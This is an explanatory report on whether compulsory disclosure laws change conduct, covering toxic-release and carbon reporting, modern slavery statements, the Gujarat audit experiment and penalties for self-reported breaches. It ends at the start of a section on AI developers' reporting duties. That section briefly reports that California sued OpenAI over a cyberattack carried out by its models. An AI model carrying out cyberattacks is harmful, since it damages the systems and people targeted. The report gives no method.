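Customers seem to respond when the information reaches them at the right moment. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2020) worked with the review website Yelp and the city of San Francisco to display the city's existing hygiene scores for restaurants. According to a conference abstract of the paper, displaying the scores reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others, and a prominent warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced them by a further 9%. As with the mines, the response came from showing existing results to people who could act on them. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to earn a second one, which suggests that some of them cleaned up, although here too the evidence is the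 inspector's score.

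## Publishing emissions figures

An emissions figure, unlike a violation or a hygiene score, does not depend on a legal standard, so publishing it can reduce emissions only if someone is concerned by it.

Most of the evidence comes from two American programmes, the Toxics Release Inventory and the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. Reported toxic releases fell substantially, but it is very hard to say why. The carbon evidence is better, because researchers have emissions data for some plants that did not have to report. Several carbon studies find reductions of 7% or 8%, although some companies seem to have let emission rates rise at plants outside the programme.

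### How the Toxics Release Inventory works

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, and the first reports covered 1987. According to *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005), a manufacturing plant must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and makes or uses more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds if the plant manufactures or processes the chemical and 10,000 pounds if the plant uses it in another way, such as to clean machinery.

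The plant reports how many pounds of each chemical it released into the air, into water, onto land or into underground wells. Releases include routine chimney emissions as well as accidents. The EPA puts the figures in a public database. The inventory itself sets no limit on releases.

Between 1988 and 1994, reported releases fell by more than 45%. They fell by more than half in 22 states and rose only in three states and the District of Columbia. In 1996 the EPA described the programme as one of the country's "most common-sense, cost-effective tools" for protecting health and the environment.

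### Why the fall is hard to credit to disclosure

Nobody tracked toxic releases nationally before 1987, so there is no earlier trend for comparison. Plants that don't have to report don't appear in the database, so there is no control group. The 45% figure is a before-and-after comparison whose baseline comes from plants that were already reporting.

The thresholds can also make recorded releases fall by more than real releases. They apply to the amount of a chemical a plant handles, not the amount it releases. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a cleaning solvent and 6,000 pounds evaporate. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and the same proportion evaporates, which is about 5,660 pounds. Its real releases have fallen by 6%, but it is now below the threshold and can stop reporting the solvent. If it does, its recorded releases of the solvent fall to zero.

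The list of chemicals has changed as well. It began with about 300 chemicals and had more than 600 by 1995, and in 1997 the EPA added new industries, including metal mining and electricity generation. Additions raise the national total and deletions lower it, so a fair comparison over time should include only the chemicals and industries that the inventory covered throughout. A plant can also replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one, which may be safer or worse. Bui considers it virtually impossible to determine how often plants do this.

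Other policies also encouraged companies to cut their releases. Under a voluntary scheme called 33/50, companies agreed to cut releases of certain listed chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. The scheme was part of the inventory, so it's debatable whether its results count as an effect of disclosure or of the companies' promise to the government.

Expansions of the inventory partly make up for the missing control group. After 1995, a plant that had reported one solvent for years might have to report another for the first time. *The Effectiveness of Information Disclosure* (Bennear, Baker and colleagues, 2008) compared newly listed chemicals with old ones inside the same plants. If disclosure reduces releases, releases of the newly listed chemicals should have fallen faster. The researchers usually found no statistically significant difference, and a small improvement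 in a couple of industries, though they described these results as preliminary.

They also looked at what happened when the EPA lowered the reporting threshold for mercury to 10 pounds in 2000 and for lead to 100 pounds in 2001. They found no significant effect on mercury releases at plants reporting for the first time. Lead releases often rose relative to the comparison group, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

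The original inventory may still have worked. Bennear and colleagues point out that the main response may have come at the start, when this method can't detect it. A plant that had already repaired its leaking valves because of the chemicals first listed would have little left to repair when new ones were added.

### What happened at oil refineries

Bui chose to study petroleum refineries because crude oil makes up more than 90% of their inputs, which leaves little scope for switching to unlisted chemicals. Between 1988 and 1995, their toxic releases into the air fell by about 40%, or about 42 million pounds. Releases into water rose by almost 54%, but that was less than 3 million pounds, so refineries had not simply moved their air releases into water.

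The refineries had not cut production either. National refinery output rose by about 9% between 1987 and 1995, and it shifted towards petrol and jet fuel, which are associated with higher toxic releases. Refineries also used more of several listed chemicals between 1987 and 1992, while releases of those chemicals fell by between 1.7% and 22%. Cleaner refineries were slightly less productive, much as mines became less productive after their owners had to publish safety records. It seems that the refineries really changed how they worked and lost a little productivity as a result.

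Disclosure may not explain why refineries' toxic air releases fell. These releases closely followed emissions of ordinary air pollutants, such as sulphur oxides and particulates, which American law does limit. They fell as refineries spent more on controlling those ordinary pollutants, and were also affected by whether a refinery was in a county with stricter air rules. Equipment installed to satisfy one law can also catch chemicals reported under another. Bui concludes that much of the reduction was a by-product of conventional regulation, and that people had therefore overrated the effect of the inventory and underrated that of the regulation.

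Bui still thinks disclosure contributed, most probably because state and local governments used the data to impose stricter rules. Refineries had markedly lower toxic releases, relative to their capacity, in states with numerical goals for reducing them, which ranged from 10% to 70%. However, she recorded each state's rules as they stood in 1999, after the period she was studying, so her comparison can't establish that the goals came before the reductions. A state whose refineries were already getting cleaner would have found it easier to adopt an ambitious goal.

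Investors are a less likely explanation, at least for oil companies. Earlier studies had found that the share prices of the more toxic companies fell when the EPA released the figures. The usual calculation treats each company's share price as separate evidence, but Bui noticed that every company's figures come out on the same day. Unrelated bad news for the oil industry that day could lower many share prices at once, so the falls would not be independent evidence of a reaction to the figures. After correcting for this, she found virtually no significant reaction in share prices. In separate work on Massachusetts, she and a co-author found no significant effect of reported releases on house prices.

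### Whether the reported figures are right

All of this research relies on figures that plants report about themselves. Bui describes the database as "riddled with errors", from misspelt names and wrong addresses to plants whose reported total is smaller than the sum of its parts. Plants had no uniform standard for producing the figures, and there was no quality assurance until the 1996 reporting year. The government's quality surveys covered only about 50 plants. Researchers often leave out 1987 because the first year's data are widely accepted as unreliable.

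A change in how plants estimate their releases is a bigger problem than typing errors, which make a trend noisier but shouldn't lower it. When a plant's reported releases drop from 6,000 pounds to 5,000, the cause may be a new seal on a tank or a new formula in a spreadsheet, and both look the same in the database. To tell them apart, researchers need a second measurement that doesn't depend on the same estimate. Companies also keep revising their past figures, so the size of a reduction can depend on when researchers downloaded the data.

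### Which plants improved faster

An average can hide large differences in how plants respond to mandatory disclosure. In *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure*, Doshi, Dowell and Toffel (2011) followed thousands of plants after the EPA expanded the list of chemicals they had to report, and examined which kinds of plant improved most.

Plants close to their company's headquarters improved faster than distant ones. The researchers had predicted this because senior managers live in the community around headquarters, where a bad figure embarrasses them personally, and because companies can more easily send engineers to nearby plants. Plants owned by private companies improved faster than those owned by publicly traded companies. Both the nearby plants and the privately owned ones also made larger cuts in particularly harmful chemicals.

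The paper's abstract reports that smaller-than-average plants improved faster, but its introduction reports that larger ones did. The abstract adds that large firms reduced their overall emissions without significantly reducing the most harmful ones, relative to smaller firms. That would be unfortunate, because total pounds is the figure most readers see, and a company can lower it by cutting whatever is heaviest and cheapest to cut.

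These comparisons show who improved, but not necessarily who responded to disclosure. A plant next to headquarters might get new equipment first anyway. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) mentions a similar pattern in earlier research on electricity companies, in which the cleaner firms became cleaner after disclosure laws and the dirtier ones changed little. This fits the worry that reporting mostly affects organisations that were already improving.

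### Carbon reporting at American power plants

The federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program started in 2010. A facility that emits at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year must report its emissions to the EPA, which publishes the data online. About 8,000 facilities report, and they account for roughly half of American emissions. Like the toxics inventory, the programme does not limit emissions.

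Power plants are unusually good to study because even the small ones below the new threshold had been reporting their emissions to the federal government for years. Researchers therefore have figures from before and after 2010 for plants inside and outside the programme. The older data were public but hard to find and use, so, as with the mine-safety records, researchers can study what happens when existing information becomes more prominent.

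Yang and colleagues used data on 2,055 plants from 2004 to 2018 to measure each plant's emission rate, the carbon dioxide it emits per megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity. After 2010, the rate at reporting plants fell by 7% relative to the others, or about 130 pounds per MWh for an average reporting plant. Other versions of the calculation gave reductions from just under 4% to just over 10%.

The researchers also had the second measurement that the toxics studies lack. They calculated what each plant should have emitted from the fuel it burned and repeated the analysis, which gave a reduction of about 4% rather than 7%. The two datasets cover different years and somewhat different plants, so misreporting does not necessarily explain the gap, but 4% still looks like the safer figure.

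Cheap natural gas is the main rival explanation. Gas produces about half as much carbon dioxide as coal for the same heat, and its price fell relative to coal's over these years. Reporting plants that had burned coal or oil were much more likely to change their main fuel than similar plants outside the programme. The researchers acknowledge they can't rule out other reasons for this, but ask why a coal plant just above the reporting threshold would be more likely to switch than one just below it.

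The study compares all reporting plants with all the rest, not just plants slightly above and below the threshold, which is very low for a power station. At the sample's average emission rate, a plant reaches the 25,000-tonne threshold by generating about 27,000 MWh a year. The average plant in the sample generated 1.3 million MWh, nearly 50 times as much. Many of the reporting plants must therefore have been far larger than any of the others, and a large coal plant may have had more to gain from cheap gas than a small oil-fired one that runs on a few cold evenings. The drinking-water researchers guarded against this kind of problem by looking for a jump at the threshold. Another difficulty is that plants under the federal acid rain programme have to report whatever their size.

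The study's 7% effect was about the same in counties with stricter air rules as elsewhere. This makes it less likely that the effect was a by-product of the rules on ordinary air pollution, a possibility raised by Bui's findings at refineries.

The reduction was larger, at 10%, for plants owned by publicly traded companies, which is the reverse of what Doshi and colleagues found for toxic chemicals. Different people may care about the two kinds of figure, though neither study tests this. Investors have reason to care about carbon if they expect governments to tax or limit it one day, whereas a toxic release mainly concerns the neighbours, who can complain to a family firm as easily as to a listed one.

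### Emissions at the plants that didn't report

At companies that owned both plants that had to report their emissions and plants that did not, emission rates fell at the reporting plants and rose by 25% to 56% at the others. In the later journal version, Yang, Muller and Liang report that the 7% reduction at plant level does not hold for companies as a whole. They interpret this as companies reallocating emissions to make the published figures look better.

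If that is right, the programme changed conduct without much benefit to the climate. But a 56% rise at a small plant adds little carbon. Suppose a company has one reporting plant that emits a million tonnes a year, so that a 7% cut saves 70,000 tonnes. A small plant whose emissions rise by 56%, from 16,000 tonnes to the reporting threshold of 25,000, adds only 9,000. Assuming that output stays the same, it would take about eight such plants to cancel the saving, and any that went above the threshold would have to start reporting. The average company in the 2021 sample owned between five and six plants, of which about four reported, leaving only one or two that did not.

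So the shift would cancel only a small part of the gain for a company like this one, but it could cancel all of it for a company whose reporting plants are small. The evidence for the company-level result is also weaker. The 2021 version had only 744 annual observations of companies, and in 93% of them the company owned at least one reporting plant, which left few companies for comparison. Not finding a reduction in such a sample doesn't show that there wasn't one.

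Theory nevertheless predicts shifting. *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, a theoretical paper, gives a rationale for making firms disclose their direct emissions and those of their suppliers and customers, but concludes that such rules cause emissions to leak elsewhere. The toxics inventory has the same weakness wherever a plant can swap a listed chemical for an unlisted one or, as Cohen noted, turn a polluting subsidiary into an outside supplier.

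Lowering the threshold is the obvious remedy. Washington State has now done this for electric power companies, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again*. Their threshold will fall from 10,000 tonnes to zero, starting with their 2027 emissions. This leaves them nowhere in the state to emit without reporting, but many of the reports will cover very small amounts.

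### Other studies of carbon reporting

Studies of other carbon reporting rules, or of other organisations under the same one, have used different control groups. The main comparisons are as follows:

| Who had to report | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US power plants | US power plants that did not report | Emission rate fell by 7% |
| Other US industrial facilities | Canadian facilities | Emissions fell by 7.9% |
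| US companies covered by the federal programme | Companies not covered | Carbon intensity improved, total emissions did not |
| UK-incorporated listed companies | Other European companies | Emissions fell by about 8% |

Since 2013, the British rule has required listed companies to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions. Many of their individual sites already appeared in a public European register, but complicated ownership structures made it hard to work out a whole company's emissions. Downar and co-authors, whose work Yang and colleagues discuss, compared site-level data from before and after the change and found the 8% reduction shown in the table. The companies' gross profit margins did not change significantly, so the reductions don't seem to have cost them much. However, the estimate would also include the effect of any other British policy that began at about the same time and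 affected the same sites.

The British case also bears on the argument that reporting laws merely record what willing organisations would do anyway. Yang and colleagues cite research by Grewal, which found that even companies that had published their emissions voluntarily before 2013 made further reductions once reporting became compulsory. Managers may care more about their own company's figures when competitors have to publish theirs too.

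Tomar's study of other American facilities supports that idea. It found that measuring emissions did not seem to reduce them until the figures became public, and that facilities then used their peers' figures to judge their own performance. Concern about future laws also appeared to motivate them. But most of these facilities had no earlier emissions data, so the only pre-publication data were from 2010, when they were already collecting figures for their first reports. One year is not enough to check whether emissions from American and Canadian facilities had been following similar trends.

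Not every study finds an effect. Matisoff's 2013 paper, also cited by Yang and colleagues, found that compulsory reporting under state programmes made no difference to power plants' emissions performance. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies covered by the federal programme improved their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) significantly more than other companies did, but their absolute emissions did not improve by more.

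Both halves of that result can be true at once. If a company's intensity falls by 7% while its business grows by 10%, its emissions are

1.10 × 0.93 ≈ 1.02

times what they were, a rise of about 2%. Without the improvement they would have risen by 10%, so the company's conduct may well have changed. But the atmosphere responds to tonnes, and the main power-plant result is also about rates. The British study and the one with Canadian controls are the more encouraging ones for the climate, because they found that emissions themselves had fallen.

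### What a number allows that a narrative does not

Emissions figures let readers rank facilities that have almost nothing in common except that they report the same quantity. The Environmental Integrity Project's *2024 Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data*, a list of the largest emitters, ranks a steel mill in Gary, Indiana, eighth with 10.7 million tonnes and a power station in Georgia tenth with 10.5 million. Readers could not rank two Scottish councils by their biodiversity reports, even though the councils do much the same job.

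Outsiders can also add up published emissions figures and check them against other data. In *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data*, Barrett, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) used the figures to look at trends across the programme. Yang and colleagues divided emissions by electricity generated and compared the result with the fuel each plant had bought and burned.

The rising rates at small plants are the best example. An electricity company writing a narrative report could have truthfully described the new gas turbines at its largest power station, and would have had no reason to mention an old oil burner at a small plant. The researchers noticed the oil burners only because a different law required those plants to submit figures too. Published figures are therefore most informative about what a company does when figures also exist for the things it doesn't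 have to publish.

### The American programme in 2026

The federal greenhouse gas reporting programme may soon end for most facilities. In September 2025, EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) proposed removing the reporting obligations for most types of source. The proposal covers 46 source categories, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). Parts of the oil and gas industry would stay in the programme but would not have to report until 2034.

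In a statement quoted in ESG Post's *US EPA extends greenhouse gas reporting deadline to October 2026*, the agency said that the programme "has no material impact on improving human health and the environment". That claim is hard to reconcile with reductions of 4% to 8%, if those figures are right. Someone defending it could cite the study by Bauckloh and colleagues, which found no effect on companies' total emissions.

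The proposal is not yet final. The EPA has postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions twice, first from March to October 2026 and then to 10 March 2027 (EPA, *GHGRP 2025 reporting deadline extended to March 10, 2027*, 2026). The agency received more than 50,000 comments on the proposal, and its reporting software was not ready for the October date. Two environmental groups challenged the second postponement in court on 22 October. Reports on 2026 emissions are still due on 31 March 2027, three weeks after those for 2025.

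According to the National Law Review, some of the businesses that have to report have asked the EPA to keep all or part of the programme. A Republican and a Democratic senator urged the agency to withdraw the proposal, citing investment in carbon capture and the competitiveness of American energy exports. Colorado, which used to rely on the federal software for its state reporting scheme, has made its own forms and kept its October deadline.

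If the repeal goes ahead, researchers could check whether emission rates rise again at the plants that no longer report to the programme, as long as power plants still have to send their fuel and generation data to the Department of Energy. A rise would be good evidence that publication had been holding rates down. If rates did not rise, the result would be harder to interpret, because a company that replaced a coal boiler with a gas turbine in 2014 is not going to switch back to coal.

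## Formal compliance, and what checking and penalties add

Formal compliance means meeting the letter of a reporting duty without changing the conduct it is about. A company can publish the legally required report on time, with a director's signature, and carry on as before. The report can even be true, as it was when the port authority reported its unmown corner as a wildflower area without changing anything.

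Required figures leave less room for merely formal compliance than free prose does, but someone still has to measure honestly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution, and more than a quarter of the auditors' readings falsely put the factory within the legal limit. In an experiment, factories no longer chose or paid their auditors, and other people repeated some of the measurements. Most of the false readings disappeared, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

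### Why organisations settle for paperwork

John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders regard them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. A hospital may set up a planning committee because respectable hospitals have one. If the committee's plans would disrupt the wards, the hospital keeps the committee and lets ward staff ignore its plans. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling, and expected organisations that practise it to avoid close inspection, since an inspector would notice the gap between the formal structure and the work.

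For compliance reports, the theory predicts that a good report will be a poor guide to conduct, and that organisations will accept a duty to report more readily than an inspection. If independent inspections generally confirmed the reports, that would be evidence against the theory. The Scottish filing rate is also hard for the theory to explain. A short report is an easy way to look respectable, yet 45% of public bodies did not file one for 2021–23. Perhaps a report earns no approval if nobody reads it, and Scottish bodies had little sign that anyone did, because they got no routine feedback.

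Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) examines how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but was vague about what employers had to do. It also governed procedures more than results, and enforcement was weak. Many employers responded by setting up equal-opportunity offices and writing anti-discrimination rules, which they could point to as evidence of good faith.

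Edelman's account predicts more formal compliance under a vague duty, such as "to further the conservation of biodiversity", than under a precise one, such as a numerical limit on bacteria in tap water. If a vague, unenforced duty changed conduct as much as a precise one, that would be evidence against her account. She did not think the new offices were necessarily empty gestures, because their staff could start pressing for real change. The Welsh biodiversity officers who used section 6 as a "hook" seem to have played a similar role.

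Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) argues that auditors often can't observe the activity they are supposed to judge, so they examine the organisation's own system for controlling it. They check, for example, whether there is a policy, whether a manager reviewed it and whether the file is complete. Organisations then learn to produce what auditors can check. If this is right, adding an audit requirement to a reporting law should improve the files more than the conduct. Evidence from outside the files that audits improved conduct would count against this view.

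### Modern slavery statements

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 is essentially a pure reporting duty. Companies that do business in the UK and have an annual turnover of at least £36 million must publish a statement each financial year describing the steps they have taken to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their business and supply chains. The board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and a company with a website must link to it from the home page. Slavery and trafficking are crimes under other parts of the Act, but section 54 does not require a company to look for them among its suppliers, and a company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps.

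Few directors would want to sign that sentence. Describing a policy is easier, and the Act allows this because it lists topics that a statement may cover, such as staff training and checks on suppliers, without requiring any of them. Ministers can ask a court to order a company to publish a statement, but even a feeble one would satisfy the order. The Act therefore meets all of Edelman's conditions for symbolic compliance.

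In 2019 an independent review of the Act, led by the parliamentarians Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, estimated that about 40% of companies were not complying. It could not give an exact figure because the government had no public list of the companies covered. The lack of such a list also makes the Scottish and Welsh counts uncertain. Large listed companies seem to do better. In 2022 the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees British company reporting, published research on a sample of them. About one in ten had no statement, and only about a third of the statements were clear and easy to read.

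There is much less evidence on conduct. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a charity that had collected the statements for five years, concluded in 2021 that the Act had not significantly improved company practice. It judged largely from what companies disclosed, so it could have missed changes they did not report.

Genevieve LeBaron and Andreas Rühmkorf (2017), in *Steering CSR Through Home State Regulation*, compared how 25 of Britain's largest listed companies had responded to the Modern Slavery Act and to the Bribery Act 2010. Under the Bribery Act, a company commits a crime if someone acting for it pays a bribe on its behalf, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The companies' commitments on bribery were firmer and went deeper into their dealings with suppliers than their commitments on forced labour.

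The same companies faced both laws, so a general difference in their attitudes can't explain the result. But the Bribery Act was several years older, so companies had had more time to respond to it. The researchers also compared policies and supplier codes, which are paperwork too, and a strict clause in a contract does not show that anyone visited the factory.

Reform proposals would either improve the statements or add a substantive duty to act. In 2020 the government promised to make the listed topics compulsory, set a single deadline and extend the requirement to large public bodies. In 2022 it announced a bill that would have added civil penalties, but never introduced it. A House of Lords committee called for compulsory content and sanctions in October 2024, and the Home Office issued fuller guidance in March 2025. In July 2025 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended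 that companies should also have to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains and act on them.

Australia's experience suggests that compulsory topics may not achieve much without checking and penalties. Its Modern Slavery Act 2018 sets out what a statement must cover, but came into force without penalties. John McMillan's official review of the Act in 2023 found no hard evidence that it had yet caused meaningful change for people living in modern slavery. The Act was only a few years old and such change would be very hard to measure, so this finding is only weak evidence that the Act had failed. McMillan recommended introducing penalties and requiring companies to have a system for checking their supply chains.

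### The audit experiment in Gujarat

With the right equipment, pollution from a factory pipe is easier to measure than forced labour in a supply chain. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) uses such pollution measurements to test whether checking can be made to work.

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. A certified audit firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and sent its report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The scheme's formal safeguards included a ban on a firm auditing the same factory more than three years running, and the regulator's power to withdraw a firm's certificate for inaccurate reports.

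Everyone involved thought the system worked badly. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements. Industry went to court to have the requirement abolished, arguing that the regulator did not follow up the reports. The regulator only skimmed the reports because it believed they were inaccurate.

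The experiment covered 473 factories, most of them textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put about half of them under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks.
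- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 73% of factories were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, and only 7% were above it. In the repeat readings, 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

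Honest readings can cluster just below a limit if factories spend exactly enough on filters to get under it, or if officials set the limit where most factories already were. In either case the repeat readings would have clustered there too, and they did not. The repeat readings also showed more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Apparently it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure slightly under the limit than to measure a very low one.

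The regression results of Duflo and colleagues imply roughly the following shares across all the pollutants they compared:

| Audit rules | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to repeats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules removed about 80% of the false passes. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and these firms reported higher pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. So the reform did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

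About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The researchers had good reason to believe the extreme readings, because those factories had records of breaking the limits and their other samples were dirty too.

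The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The improvement came from the dirtiest factories, most of which apparently cut their pollution but stayed over the limit. This matches how the regulator used its powers, which gave a factory slightly over the limit little to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when it found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when it found pollution above ten times the limit.

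The pollution results are evidence against a general claim that audits only improve paperwork. But these auditors measured chemicals, and others could repeat their measurements. An auditor of a modern slavery statement would more likely check whether the company had a policy, which is the kind of audit Power had in mind.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, because the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose sharply when it began. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the money without reporting more accurately. The researchers tentatively estimated a cost of $1,300 and a benefit of $7,300 per factory, but both figures depend on several strong assumptions.

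More checking does not always raise compliance much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a parallel experiment in which the same four economists and the Gujarat regulator increased inspections at randomly chosen factories. Compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors normally use their judgement to visit the factories where they expect the worst pollution, but many of the factories that received extra visits were not polluting enough to face a serious penalty.

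### Companies that promise to police themselves

Repeat visits cost money, so regulators also encourage companies to find their own violations. Since the mid-1990s, the EPA has reduced penalties for companies that look for violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. A company that uses this policy in effect promises to keep checking itself.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act kept their promises to self-regulate. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

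The first two findings may be compatible, even though surveillance and threats are both forms of pressure. A facility that makes a promise in response to a particular threat may do so mainly to make the threat go away. Regular inspections continue after the promise, so they keep giving the facility a reason to honour it.

Regulators did not assign surveillance or threats at random, so differences between the facilities may explain some of the result. Even so, the finding about poor compliers weakens the case that self-policing will reform the worst organisations. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can draw on the motivation of willing organisations but can't replace enforcement based on deterrence.

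Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found something similar among Chinese companies with certificates for international management standards. How far a certified company complied depended partly on its capabilities, but also on how closely its customers monitored it and what sanctions it expected from them. Customers can therefore help enforce a standard if they have leverage over the company and use it.

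### A smaller fine for owning up

How big should the discount be for a company that reports its own breach? Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out the economics. Suppose a regulator finds one hidden breach in ten and fines the company 100,000. A company that hides a breach can expect to pay, on average,

0.10 × 100,000 = 10,000.

If the regulator charges a company 9,900 for a breach it reports itself, reporting costs slightly less than hiding the breach, which has an expected cost of 10,000. Deterrence hardly changes, because the expected cost of committing a breach falls by only 1%. The only companies newly tempted are those that would gain between 9,900 and 10,000 from a breach.

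Other discounts work less well:

| Fine for a reported breach | Cheaper choice | Expected cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Report | 0 |
| 5,000 | Report | 5,000 |
| 9,900 | Report | 9,900 |
| 100,000 | Hide | 10,000 |

An amnesty for reported breaches gets every breach reported, but it also removes the penalty for committing one. If a reported breach carries the full fine, companies have no reason to report it, and the regulator has to find every breach itself.

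In the model, self-reporting lets companies replace a small risk of a ruinous fine with a certain but manageable fine, and it spares the regulator from having to detect those companies.

How much investigation self-reporting saves a regulator depends on what the regulator can already see. Suppose it knows of 100 oil spills in a harbour, each from an unknown ship. If an investigation always identifies the ship, the regulator needs to investigate ten spills to keep the chance of being caught at one in ten. If 90 captains report their spills, it needs to investigate only one of the remaining ten to keep that chance the same.

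Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 factories commit breaches that nobody can see from outside, and the regulator inspects 100 factories at random. Even if all the factories in breach report themselves, the regulator must still inspect 90 of the other 900, because otherwise factories could hide breaches without risk of being caught. Those inspections will find no breaches, and finance ministry officials will eventually question whether the inspectors are needed.

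The calculation also assumes that the company knows it has committed a breach and can realistically estimate its chance of being caught. A company that puts the chance at 5% expects to pay 5,000 if it hides the breach, so it won't pay 9,900 to report it. Companies that are good at hiding breaches will therefore report them less often than other companies, so the breaches that are hardest for the regulator to find will be reported least.

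Publicity causes more trouble still. Suppose that news of a breach costs the company 50,000 in lost contracts, whether it reports the breach or gets caught. Hiding now costs, on average,

0.10 × (100,000 + 50,000) = 15,000,

while reporting costs 9,900 + 50,000 = 59,900. The company would hide the breach even if the regulator charged nothing for reporting it. With the same fines, the regulator would have to find about 40% of hidden breaches to make reporting worthwhile.

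This is consistent with the mine-safety evidence, because inspectors had already recorded those violations and the owners could not hide them. Publicity can discourage breaches that regulators know about while making companies more reluctant to reveal those they don't. Lawmakers who rely on companies to disclose their own breaches may have to choose between keeping the reports confidential and making detection much better.

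### Penalties and candour

Opponents of penalties in reporting laws often say that penalties would make reports more guarded. The concern is reasonable. A compliance officer might write "we found two suppliers holding workers' passports", which is useful to readers. If that sentence could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers may change it to "we continue to monitor our supply chain", which is also true but less informative.

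Gujarat provides some evidence for this. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, so they had the most reason not to submit an audit. Each year, about 30% of the factories in the experiment did not submit one, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for it. Some of them may not have been eligible. But when Duflo and colleagues looked only at factories that had submitted audits, the reduction in pollution was smaller and not statistically significant. They took this as a sign that especially dirty factories under the old rules had not submitted audits.

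The objection applies mainly to penalties for what a report admits. A fine for failing to file gives a company no reason to leave anything out, although it may produce more empty reports. A penalty for concealment can even encourage candour, as it does in the model, as long as the company pays less for a breach it admits than for one it conceals. A penalty for false statements deters fabrication but also makes a vague claim safer than a specific one, so it probably works best where the law requires particular facts or figures.

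Aviation has gone furthest in protecting people who report candidly. American pilots can report safety incidents to a confidential system that NASA runs on behalf of the aviation regulator. NASA removes names and identifying details before it releases anything, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. The system is useful for learning what goes wrong in cockpits, but would not suit a law meant to show residents or customers how a particular organisation behaves.

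Light penalties have not made other reports especially frank. The Scottish biodiversity duty has no penalty for a bad report, and section 54 has no fine for a poor statement, yet neither has produced much open discussion of failure. Pilots have a reason to be candid, because reporting earns them protection. A company that discloses forced labour at a supplier in its modern slavery statement gets no such protection, and may attract bad press.

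## What AI developers must report and what they have reported so far

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, already have reporting duties in California and the European Union. New York and Illinois will add their own from 1 January 2027. The developers write most of the reports themselves, as Scottish and Welsh public bodies do, but they face fines for failing to publish or for making false statements.

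The record is still short. In the first eleven months of California's law, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own published safety plan, and the state sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its models had carried out. But the state sued under much older laws, and the new law apparently did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

### What each law requires

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", defined as those that, together with their affiliated companies, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

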